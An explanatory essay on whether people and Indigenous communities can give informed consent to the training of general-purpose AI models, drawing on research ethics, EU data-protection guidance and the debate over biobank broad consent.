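# Prior and informed consent for general-purpose AI models whose uses cannot be foreseen

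## What consent is for, and how a general-purpose model uses data

Informed consent is a voluntary decision by a competent person or body that understands what it is agreeing to. Medicine and research on human subjects depend on it, and data-protection law and the rights of Indigenous Peoples use versions of it. In all of these fields, the decision comes before the act being consented to.

Developers train a general-purpose AI model on broad data, and people can then use it for many tasks that nobody had specified at the time of training. A model that learned from web pages, books and recorded speech may later translate, write computer code, imitate a voice or answer medical questions. This makes prior consent difficult, because the people whose words went into the model would have had to agree before anyone could list those uses. Indigenous Peoples face a further difficulty, because the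 standard that applies to them calls for the people as a whole to decide beforehand.

### What consent does

Consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone, an effect some philosophers call its "moral magic". For example, a patient's permission makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a person, A, as consenting to B's doing something to A under a certain description, so the permission covers only the act as described. In the entry's example, a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of an examination for cancer has not agreed to the same touch for some other reason.

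There is less agreement on why anyone should need permission for a harmless or even helpful act. On one account, consent protects people from harm, since they usually judge their own interests better than a doctor or researcher does. Other accounts base it on a person's authority over a private sphere, or on the danger of leaving one party under another's arbitrary control. The difference matters for data. Experiments on stored tissue don't threaten the donor's health, so if consent only protected people from injury, it would be hard to explain why researchers should ask for it. Much the same is true of archived recordings.

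Valid consent has four standard conditions. The person must be competent to decide. The decision must be voluntary, free of threats and, on most accounts, of rewards so large that they cloud judgment. The person must receive the relevant information, and must also understand it. Participants in drug trials often sign a full and accurate form without understanding that they may receive a placebo. The same problem arises with online agreements. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a comparison of public and practitioner views of AI development, describes platforms whose users supposedly consent to "AI purposes", though lay users do not fully know what they have agreed to.

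The modern consent requirement dates from the trials, after the Second World War, of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code*, a set of standards for judging them, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Before a subject accepts, the researcher must explain the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods, and all hazards "reasonably to be expected". The subject must be free to end the experiment if continuing seems impossible to them. Each person who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment must check the quality of the consent, and cannot delegate that duty with impunity.

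Later codes for research built on this one. In the United States, a national commission wrote *The Belmont Report* (1979), which divided the consent process into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission thought that research subjects might need more information than patients, because they take on risks for the sake of knowledge rather than for care they need, perhaps in a procedure that nobody fully understands yet. It therefore suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard, which requires enough information for such a person to decide whether to take part in furthering knowledge.

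These rules were developed for cases with one individual, one researcher and one experiment. Consent also differs between fields. Someone who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot withdraw consent, while a research subject can withdraw at any time. An agreement to supply training data might follow either pattern, and the parties may assume different ones.

### The life of a model

Suppose a community holds 500 hours of recorded stories in its own language. By custom, only certain people may hear some of the stories. A developer asks to train a general-purpose speech and text model on the recordings. The case is invented, but each step the developer would take is ordinary practice.

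A request to use data for a general-purpose model covers several acts, though it sounds like one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of such a system into stages, which often overlap and are sometimes carried out by different developers. In the first, collection and curation, the developer copies the data, and workers clean, sort and label them, doing much of this by hand. This stage can already cause harm, because a contractor who transcribes a restricted story hears it even if no one goes on to train a model.

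Developers also use data that other people collected for other reasons. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) discusses models that learn from recordings of brain activity. Developers can train these models on decades of public datasets, which different teams gathered under different protocols. This weakens the connection between the terms participants accepted and the applications their data serve.

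In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model. The model typically performs a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting a missing word from the words around it. After each error, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The final weights combine patterns from all the data and contain some memorised passages, but no separate portion of them corresponds to the community's stories. Five hundred hours of recordings is a tiny fraction of the data, but if few other recordings of the language exist, it could provide most of what the model learns about that language.

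Pre-training also creates the uncertainty about uses. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" and stressed that such a model's behaviour emerges from training instead of being explicitly built in. Their example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. It could take on a new task from a description in the prompt, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so or expected that it would. Some uses are easier to foresee. No developer today would be surprised that a model trained on speech can transcribe, translate or imitate a voice.

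Fine-tuning, which follows pre-training, is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset to prepare the model for a particular task, such as reading radiological images. The recordings might be used only at this stage, to turn an existing model into a transcription tool for the community's language. Consent to this is much narrower than consent to pre-training, although an engineer would call both training.

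To deploy the model, the developer combines it with other software, such as a chat window and filters against harmful content, and opens it to users or other companies. Every request then produces new output. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system and gives explicit permission for audiobook narration. The same model could later generate that voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. The community's storytellers would face the same risk.

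A developer can deploy a model while keeping the weights on machines it controls. If it releases the weights, anyone can download them and run the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot reverse that release, but a developer that finds a hazard in a closed model can patch the model or pull it from distribution.

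Reuse by others comes last and has no natural end. People modify open-weight models and pass them on, often across borders, and the models are difficult to track. Some people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so a developer's promise to block certain uses may not hold after release. Closed models can also be reused through distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an older one. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) that by the second or third generation of models trained on such synthetic data, nobody can trace the people whose work made the data possible.

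A form that asks the community to consent to "AI training" could therefore mean copying the files, pre-training a general model, fine-tuning one tool, or everything anyone later does with the weights. The British data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to distinguish some of these. Its *Generative AI second call for evidence* treats training a core model and adapting that model as different purposes, which different organisations may control. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ICO consultation series on Gen AI second call*, the regulator also counts collecting scraped web data as a separate purpose. The ICO accepts that purposes are harder to define at the early stages but still wants them to be detailed and specific.

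This approach rests on purpose limitation, the data-protection rule that organisations must collect personal data for stated purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Comments to the ICO on Generative AI* (Bhatti, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the rule cannot sensibly apply to a general-purpose model, because its potential uses are unknown by definition. Bhatti would apply it to the organisations that fine-tune models for deployment. That would put the duty on whoever knows the use, but it would also let the first developer pre-train on the recordings without naming any use. Pre-training is the step the community would find hardest to undo.

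Engineers have had the same difficulty with wording. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a vocabulary for stating how automated systems may use online material. An earlier draft had one category for producing foundation models and another for search. The working group failed to reach consensus on its main drafts, and its chairs proposed cutting back the contentious terms. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is a further draft, published in September 2026. Even if the vocabulary is finished, it would only express preferences, because the group is not building a way to enforce them.

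### Kinds of consent

Research ethics has terms for consent of different scope, mostly from the debate over biobanks, which store blood, DNA and tissue for later studies. Specific consent covers one described study or use. Broad consent is given once and covers a described range of future uses, usually with a named body deciding on each use. Blanket consent covers any future use. Dynamic consent provides a continuing channel through which people can answer new requests and change earlier answers.

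Broad consent differs from blanket consent only in requiring governance. Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues (2017), in *'It is an entrustment'*, a study of genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, define broad consent as covering future research of any kind at any time "with appropriate governance processes in place". The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* requires specific consent for a research project and has a separate rule for collections that serve "multiple and indefinite uses".

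For the recordings, specific consent might cover one transcription tool, while broad consent might cover language teaching and research, with a community board ruling on each proposal. Hutiri and colleagues doubt that consent at the training stage can stay so narrow. They see it as a binary choice that gives no direct control over how, where or for how long a model is used to rights holders, who must therefore trust the developer to keep its word indefinitely. This is clearly true of released weights but less true of a closed model, whose developer can still refuse a use and can bind itself by contract to do so. Hutiri and colleagues propose additional checks when a user requests an output and when people distribute the result.

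One person can give all four kinds of consent for their own data, but the stories may not belong to any one person. Folk songs and traditional music often have no traceable individual creator, as Hutiri and colleagues note, and the communities that cherish them may not see them as individual property. The stories would then call for collective consent, a decision made by or for a group about data that concern the group, as well as the storyteller's signature.

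For Indigenous Peoples, the best-known standard of this sort is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets out. It means that a people decides without pressure, beforehand and with full information. The CARE principles (Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics), published in 2019, deal with the governance of Indigenous data. The term covers data, information or knowledge that is from or about Indigenous Peoples or may affect them, including language, culture and genetic data.

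### Where the difficulty lies

Not knowing the future does not by itself make consent invalid. The Nuremberg Code requires disclosure only of hazards that one could reasonably expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ethicists still consider informed consent possible when side effects are unknown purely because the science is at an early stage. A developer could similarly argue that the community knows it is permitting training, and that the later uses are effects of training that nobody can list yet.

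The analogy is weaker than it looks. A volunteer who takes an experimental drug does not know what it will do, but no one makes a further decision between the pill and the side effect. Before a community's recordings become a synthetic storyteller selling insurance, several people decide to deploy the model, release the weights, fine-tune them and type the request. If these are new acts, the community's consent never described them. The problem is then the scope of the consent, and telling the community more about training would not help. If they are only effects of an act that the community did permit, the problem is a lack of information, and a frank statement of what the developer does not know might be enough. Pistilli and Trevelin treat the two problems as one when they call the trouble a "scope problem" and conclude that it undermines the "informed" part of informed consent.

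Competence and voluntariness can also fail, but they could fail just as easily if every use were known in advance. The narrower question is which condition of consent fails when a person or a people agrees to the training of a general-purpose model whose later uses are unknown, and whether anything can repair it.

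## What a developer can disclose before training

The developer asking for the community's 500 hours of recordings cannot say everything the finished model will do, but it can say a good deal. It may describe some things as unknowable when it has not decided them.

### Kinds of unknown

A developer can most easily describe the tasks the model will do. The main tasks for a speech and text model are already familiar, so only the less common ones would be uncertain. It is harder to predict how well the model will do each task, especially in a language with few recordings and perhaps no standard test. It is harder still to predict what the model will say about the community. The developer can warn that models invent customs and repeat memorised passages, and can measure how often its earlier models did so, but it cannot predict the exact statements.

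The developer partly determines who will use the model and what others will build on it. It can name the kinds of customer it will accept if it keeps the weights, but not if it releases them. A developer that says it cannot know who will use its model may simply not have decided yet how to release it, and the community can reasonably ask it to decide before seeking consent.

A developer can describe the risks it foresees, including those it cannot put odds on, but not uses that nobody has thought of. Suppose tests on its previous model extracted recognisable passages from 2 in every 1,000 recordings. The community could weigh that risk against the value of a transcription tool, much as a patient weighs the chance of an infection. Nobody could say how often fraudsters might clone a storyteller's voice to get money from relatives, but the developer can describe the danger and the community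 can refuse to accept it. For uses nobody has foreseen, the developer can say at most that they will probably appear, and who will decide about them when they do.

The list of known risks also depends on who writes it. A storyteller would immediately see the risk that a model might tell a story in July that custom allows only in winter, but an engineer may not. The Nuremberg Code's phrase "reasonably to be expected" doesn't specify whose expectations count. A developer that writes its list before talking to the community will miss risks that someone there could have foreseen.

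### What developers can predict

Developers can forecast one result of training fairly well. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of its data, and it falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The usual formula for this regularity, called a scaling law, is

L(p, d) = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

where L is the loss, p the number of weights and d the amount of data. Researchers fit the other values to small training runs. The two fractions shrink as p and d increase, and E is the loss that remains however large the model becomes.

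Lourie, Cho and colleagues showed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that the scaling law holds even for models with only 4 million weights, if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 256, they obtained an accurate one, fitted on models of up to 34 million weights and tested on a model of 268 million. They still advise caution, because small errors compound when a developer extrapolates to much larger models.

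A loss forecast would mean little to the community, because loss is an average over all the training data and the recordings barely affect it. Lourie and colleagues also rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities. That finding holds only while the training data stay fixed, but the community wants to know what will change when its recordings are added.

Particular abilities improve less predictably with scale than loss does. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or fluctuated too much to interpret. The same test could also show different patterns in two studies that differed in details such as the number of answer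 choices.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They studied the best scores that developers reach with a given amount of computation, rather than the average scores. Using about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves, they drew a line for each of six tests that 98% of models should fall below. On four of the tests, lines fitted to older models held for newer ones to within two percentage points. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the line. A developer that knows its computing budget can thus give a rough ceiling for many abilities.

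All these forecasts predict results on existing tests. They help estimate how well a model will do a task on the list, but they cannot identify tasks that are missing from it. There may be no test for the community's language, in which case these forecasts would not cover it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and which appear abruptly once models pass a certain size. If that is right, a developer could test a series of small models, find no sign of an ability and then train a large model that has it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still presents the matter as contested.

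Suppose a test gives credit only for a ten-digit answer with every digit correct. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will answer about 0.6% of the questions correctly, while a model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will answer about 35% correctly. Someone who looked only at the test scores would see an ability appear suddenly, although the model's accuracy on single digits had improved steadily.

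*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a proposal by Du and colleagues to call an ability emergent if models with high training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They found such thresholds in loss on certain tasks, even with smooth measures. The paper also discusses an objection from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt).

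A third position has gained evidence since 2025. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) argues that the jumps are real but that chance decides which training runs show them. The researchers took small language models, reset part of each one at random 80 times and continued training on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. With one such mixture, the models with half a billion weights split into two groups. One group could hardly produce an answer in the right format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. The models with 1.5 billion weights all scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The split among the smaller models remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, so the choice of measure alone cannot explain it.

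Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness within training. They followed ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and recorded when each run learned to continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly and at a different point in each run. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. The jump came when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved shortly before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. Larger models succeeded more reliably in both studies, and commercial models are far larger than these, so chance may matter less for them.

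The dispute matters less for consent than one might expect. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use "emergent" to mean either that an ability jumps suddenly with scale or that nobody explicitly trained it. Untrained abilities cause most of the trouble for disclosure, because even when an ability improves smoothly with scale, only a developer that has thought to test for the ability can predict it. The developer can run more tests after training and before anyone uses the model, but by then it has already trained on the recordings.

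OpenAI reported in "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets, though specialised models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Specialised biology models already did this kind of work, so a developer could have listed protein design as a possible use years earlier. It would have been much harder to predict whether or when a general-purpose model could do it.

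"'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers" (AFP, October 2026) describes people using general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. An engineer, Carter Church, decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The letter had been safe to leave in an archive only because nobody could read it, and the models changed that. The recordings could be protected in the same way. An elder might have allowed a recording because few outsiders understand the language, and a model that learns to translate it would end that protection. The developer can foresee this because translation is one of the things it wants the model to do.

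### The consent gap

Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, believe that a better list of uses would not be enough to resolve the difficulty. They identify three challenges, which they call the scope problem, the temporality problem and the autonomy trap.

The scope problem begins with people who never learn that anyone is using their data. Clearview AI, for example, collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites for a facial recognition system without telling the people in them. When a developer does ask permission, people still cannot anticipate the endless outputs a generative model can produce. Each round of further training weakens the link between the original permission and what the model produces, which Pistilli and Trevelin call "representational drift". They also point out that companies can infer information people never disclosed.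 The American retailer Target used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. The customers could not easily have guessed what those purchases would reveal.

The temporality problem is that a person consents at one moment, but the model's use of their data has no fixed end. The data's influence persists in the weights and is hard to remove. Fine-tuning and distillation can also carry it into later models. Pistilli and Trevelin call the result "consent decay", a gradual weakening of the link between the authorisation and the uses that follow.

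In the autonomy trap, people consent in order to control their own affairs, but their consent may help build systems that reduce that control. For example, someone who shares their financial history may contribute to a lending model that later restricts their access to credit. Someone who shares their voice may enable the use of a synthetic version in statements that conflict with that person's values, and listeners will attribute the words to that person.

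Together these challenges produce the "consent gap". Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people can agree to the initial collection of their data and to specific uses, but cannot meaningfully agree to the many outputs that the data may make possible. In their view, more explanation would do little to close the gap, because developers cannot fully predict or explain a model's outputs, most people lack the training to interpret technical documents, and no form could list every output.

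Pistilli and Trevelin are inconsistent about how much this proves. In one heading they write that informed consent "becomes impossible", but in their conclusion they call the conventional notion "increasingly insufficient" and ask how it should evolve. Their evidence supports the weaker claim. Clearview AI never asked anyone for consent, so its case cannot show what would have happened if it had. The endless outputs are also less of an obstacle than they seem, because consent covers a described kind of act and nobody has to foresee each instance. A patient who agrees to abdominal surgery does not picture every cut. In the audiobook example, the voice actor permitted millions of sentences that nobody had yet written, but did not permit political endorsements. Kinds of use that the description leaves out are a real difficulty, but there are far fewer of them than there are outputs.

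The other two challenges have familiar counterparts. People can validly consent to irreversible acts, such as donating a kidney, if they know the acts are irreversible. Permanence invalidates consent only under standards that guarantee a right to withdraw, such as those in research ethics and European data-protection law. Many ordinary agreements also limit later choices. A borrower can knowingly accept a mortgage that does so for decades. If the person could not have known how the model would limit them, the autonomy trap is a case of the scope problem.

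Pistilli and Trevelin give Apple's HealthKit and ResearchKit as an example of good consent practice. Both ask users before health data go to an app or a researcher, and let them control which data they share, with whom and for what purpose. This works because each request names a recipient and a purpose, so the example supports consent for narrow uses of AI but does little for a general-purpose model. Because such a model's uses cannot all be foreseen, consent to its training will be incomplete. It can cover the training and the kinds of use that the parties describe, but not other uses. Whether such partial consent is valid at all is a separate question.

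### What counts as a stated purpose

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. If an organisation has several purposes, the person must be able to agree to each. An organisation that relies on another legal ground is still bound by purpose limitation, so it needs a "specified, explicit and legitimate" purpose before it builds a training dataset from personal data.

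For general-purpose systems, France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, requires the developer to name the type of system and list the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. The CNIL accepts, for example, the development of a large language model able to "answer questions, generate text according to context", translate, summarise, correct and classify text. It also accepts "a voice recognition model capable of identifying a speaker", along with the speaker's language, age and gender. It rejects "Development of a generative AI model", which lists no capabilities, "Development of a model to identify a person's age", which doesn't give the type of model, and "Development and improvement of an AI system", which gives neither.

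Some developers have objected that they cannot specify a purpose for a model that may develop traits nobody anticipated. The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) replies that the purpose requirement must still apply, in a form adapted to AI. The regulator's detailed guidance calls for a list of reasonably foreseeable capabilities, but its *AI and GDPR* (2025) promises a flexible approach in which a developer may "illustrate key potential functionalities". A few illustrations would be easier to supply than a list but would give contributors less information.

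For the recordings, a statement on the CNIL's model might read as follows:

> We will develop a general-purpose speech and text model. We expect it to transcribe and translate the community's language, produce new speech and text in it, answer questions about the stories, identify recorded speakers and imitate their voices. We consider voice imitation and word-for-word repetition of stories the riskiest capabilities. We will leave out every recording the community marks as restricted. We will offer the model through our own service and will not release its weights.

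The first two sentences would probably satisfy the CNIL's minimum. The rest add details it recommends, such as the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and the conditions of use. This is much better than "AI training", and the community could negotiate over every clause. But "imitate their voices" covers both a storytelling archive and an insurance advertisement. The wording describes what a model can do, while the community may care more about what someone does with it. The CNIL leaves that to a later stage, when the developer should remind deployers to define their own purposes, in statements the community may never see.

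Another weakness is that the accepted examples are broad. The CNIL's description of a language model would fit almost any chatbot, and nobody could have learned from it about uses involving proteins or ciphers. A regulator may find such a purpose precise enough for lawful data handling, but a person who agreed to it was not necessarily well informed. For scientific research, the CNIL allows even less detail at the start because researchers often cannot fully define their aims, and it lets them add information as the work proceeds.

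### Excluded by design

The CNIL also recommends that developers state any functions that they have "excluded by design". Its examples are a language model that can handle only short texts, a vision system too slow for real-time detection, and a classifier whose fixed list of categories leaves out people's feelings. These exclusions are dependable because they follow from how the system works; a classifier with no category for sadness, for example, cannot label anyone as sad.

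General-purpose models rarely have such hard limits. A developer that wants to exclude an ability usually has to remove the relevant training material, train the model to refuse, or filter its outputs. "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. So much of the skill may have survived because attacking software draws on general programming knowledge, which Moonshot presumably wanted to keep.

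This is one ability in one model, and removal might work better for isolated facts than for a general skill. Still, a contributor who read that Moonshot had excluded cyberattack material could easily have concluded that the model was bad at hacking. The invented statement for the community could mislead in the same way. A developer that leaves out the restricted recordings can say with certainty that it did not train on them, but it can't be as sure that the model will be unable to produce something close to a restricted story, because other recordings or a published retelling may contain parts of it. Removing one storyteller's voice also would not prevent imitation if the model has learned from other speakers how to copy a voice from a short sample. The developer should therefore word its promises about data and abilities separately, and support those about abilities with test results.

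### Why developers rarely rely on consent

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. Private AI developers more commonly rely on another, legitimate interest. To do so, a developer must show that its interest, which can be commercial, is lawful and clearly defined, that it needs the personal data, and that the effect on people's privacy is not disproportionate to the benefit.

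A developer that scrapes the web or downloads an existing dataset has no direct relationship with the people in it, and the CNIL concludes that obtaining their consent is "often impossible in practice". Consent must also be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give, requirements that suit general-purpose training badly. If the developer relies on legitimate interest instead, people have a right to object, which moves the burden of acting from the developer to them.

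Developers still have to inform people, but the duty can be light. If they cannot reach individuals, the CNIL may accept a general notice on a website that lists broad categories of sources or a few main examples. People's reasonable expectations also limit what a developer may collect, and the CNIL considers that people do not expect scraping of sites that block it by technical means. The CNIL's *AI* (2025) also cites an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, that the GDPR often applies to trained models because they can memorise personal data.

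EU lawmakers are considering whether to write the reliance on legitimate interest into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as Article 88c of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first explicitly opposed the article in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September, the Council's draft mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital, an explanatory passage. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that this gave businesses too little certainty.

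The Council of the EU then reversed course and restored the rule as Article 88bis in its negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis by KIberblick, explains that the article would let organisations process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

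Critics doubt that the balancing test would mean much. In its statement *AI*, the European privacy campaign group noyb calls the text "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' profits would typically override people's rights. It also considers the safeguards empty because existing law already imposes them. As KIberblick points out, the balancing test formally remains, so the effect would depend on how strictly regulators and courts apply it.

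None of this is law yet, so in December 2026 the existing GDPR still applies and developers must justify legitimate interest case by case. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, although noyb counts Germany among the text's supporters.

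Unlike with scraped data, the developer knows whom to ask for consent to use the community's recordings. According to the CNIL, consent is often the most appropriate legal basis when an organisation collects data directly from people who can refuse without harm. The stories may also reveal the speakers' religious beliefs, which are sensitive data subject to stricter rules under the GDPR. The Council's text would allow sensitive data in AI training only if it were there incidentally. The developer would be seeking these recordings on purpose, so it would probably need explicit consent from each identifiable living storyteller. The GDPR gives the community as a whole no comparable right, and it does not cover written stories that identify no living person.

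## Agreeing to uses that nobody can yet name

Biobanks, which keep tissue and health data for later research, had to ask people to agree to unknown uses long before AI developers did. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (Neamțu, Barna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clinical biobanks, some of which collect tissue during routine care, from population biobanks such as UK Biobank and the Estonian Biobank, which recruit widely. Neither kind can tell a donor which studies will use a sample, because nobody has planned most of them yet. Many large biobanks therefore ask for broad consent when the donor gives the sample, and do not ask again.

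### The objection to broad consent

Several writers on bioethics, including Bjørn Hofmann, Vilhjálmur Árnason and Timothy Caulfield, have objected that donors do not know what they are agreeing to when the later studies have not yet been designed. Donors cannot weigh the risks of such studies or tell whether the studies would offend their beliefs. On this view, they may have given some kind of permission, but not informed consent.

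Some people who review research agree. *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2014) draws on 44 interviews and six group discussions with researchers, fieldworkers, ethics committee members and community representatives in Ghana and Kenya. One committee member in Ghana called broad consent "certainly not valid", because nobody can explain the risks of research they do not yet know about.

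Broad consent can last up to 30 years in Europe, and laws, research practices and scientists' values may change radically in that time, according to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025). Donors therefore agree without knowing what studies will be done or what rules will govern them.

### Sheehan's reply

The philosopher Mark Sheehan answered the objection in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011), where he argued that broad consent can be informed. Other defenders of broad consent had relied on the benefits of research and the low risk to donors, or questioned whether informed consent should matter so much. Sheehan appealed to autonomy, a person's authority over their own life, which was the value the objectors wanted to protect.

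His argument begins with the fact that people can decide a matter themselves or decide how someone will settle it later. Suppose Fred has to leave a restaurant table and asks his companion to order for him. Fred does not know what he will eat, but his choice is still autonomous because he decided to leave the order to his companion, and nobody deceived or overruled him.

What a person needs to know depends on the choice they are making. To order the fish at a restaurant, Fred would need to know something about the fish, but to let his companion order for him, he needs to know who will be ordering and that the dish may not be the one he would have picked. The standards of informed consent apply to both choices, so Sheehan thinks "specific" and "broad" describe kinds of choice rather than kinds of consent.

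A biobank donor is in Fred's position. The donor lets the biobank choose the studies, and can do this with full understanding if the biobank explains how it will choose. The argument does not justify broad consent when the biobank explains this badly. For example, a donor who signs a broad form believing it covers only cancer research has not made the choice Sheehan defends.

That kind of misunderstanding is probably common, since even specialists find broad consent difficult. Miranda Montoya, Bravo Chamorro and colleagues (2022), in *A blank check or a global public good?*, interviewed 24 members of nine research ethics committees in Colombia. A few thought broad consent meant reuse by the same investigators or for the original purpose, and some were not comfortable explaining it.

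In Sheehan's account, the person who delegates can also state dislikes, have a vote or keep a way out. In a biobank, these might be a list of excluded kinds of research, a say in how the biobank selects studies, and a right to withdraw. Sheehan concedes that it is probably impossible to draw a line between broad consent and open consent, which sets no limits. If Fred can autonomously let his companion order dinner, it is hard to say why he could not let a stranger order all his meals for a year.

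The reply refutes the claim that nobody can validly consent to uses they cannot name. But it doesn't show that giving such consent is wise, or that a biobank or an AI developer is right to ask for it. Fred's request to his companion is sensible, but making it to the stranger would be a bad choice, even if it were an autonomous one.

### When delegation is reasonable

The restaurant case suggests a test for telling sensible delegation from foolish delegation, although Sheehan does not offer one. Fred knows his companion, so he has some idea of how they will choose, and he can mention anything he refuses to eat. The companion will have to face him afterwards. The worst likely outcome is a disappointing dinner, and if the dish is really bad, Fred can order something else. The test would then be whether the person delegating knows the delegate, can set limits, can hold the delegate accountable,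 has only a limited amount to lose and can back out.

These conditions can partly make up for one another. People trust surgeons and trustees with much more serious decisions than what to have for dinner, but they also expect professional rules, courts and insurance to protect them. The table applies the conditions to a biobank, a model that one company runs on its own machines, and an open-weight model.

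| Condition | Biobank | Model served by one company | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known delegate | The biobank and the committee that approves studies | The company, which then shares decisions with its customers and users | Anyone who downloads the weights |
| Stated limits | The biobank can exclude kinds of research and refuse applications | The company can bar uses by contract and filter requests | A licence can state limits, but users can ignore it and remove safeguards |
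| Accountability | Ethics review, and the need for future donors | Contracts, regulators and the company's own records | Nobody answers for all the uses |
| Bounded stakes | Mostly research on samples without names, though some risk of identification remains | Very many possible uses, but the company can stop one that goes wrong | Very many possible uses, and nobody can stop them all |
| Exit | The donor can withdraw from future studies | The company can delete the recordings and stop serving the model | Deleting the original leaves every copy in use |

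A well-run biobank can meet all five conditions, but the Colombian committee members doubted that they could tell which biobanks did. Research protocols usually specified where samples would go but included little about who would govern them, and the investigators who submitted them were often unfamiliar with the biobank's rules. Committee members would have felt differently about broad consent if the protocol had specified who would oversee sharing, how long later users could keep the data and how they would destroy it. Miranda Montoya and colleagues also found that community representatives on the committees read only the consent form, so they had little influence over the governance that participants were being asked to trust.

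Tindana and colleagues, in their later work on entrustment, explain why the delegate matters. Someone who receives a gift may do as they like with it, but an institution that holds samples in trust has duties to the people who gave them. They consider broad consent acceptable only where institutions genuinely try to be trustworthy and have earned the confidence of the communities that supply the samples. Some researchers in Ghana and Kenya told them that an institution that lost this confidence would lose access to samples, which could threaten its survival. An AI developer that needs a community's recordings only once does not have this reason to behave well later.

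Even a biobank that chooses its studies well can lose control of the data. *Rethinking healthcare data governance* (Martland, 2026) describes alarm in the medical sector after a recent breach at UK Biobank. A donor who trusts a committee to approve uses has given no authority to people who obtain the data without its approval. Whoever the donor trusts therefore has to be able to secure the data as well as judge research.

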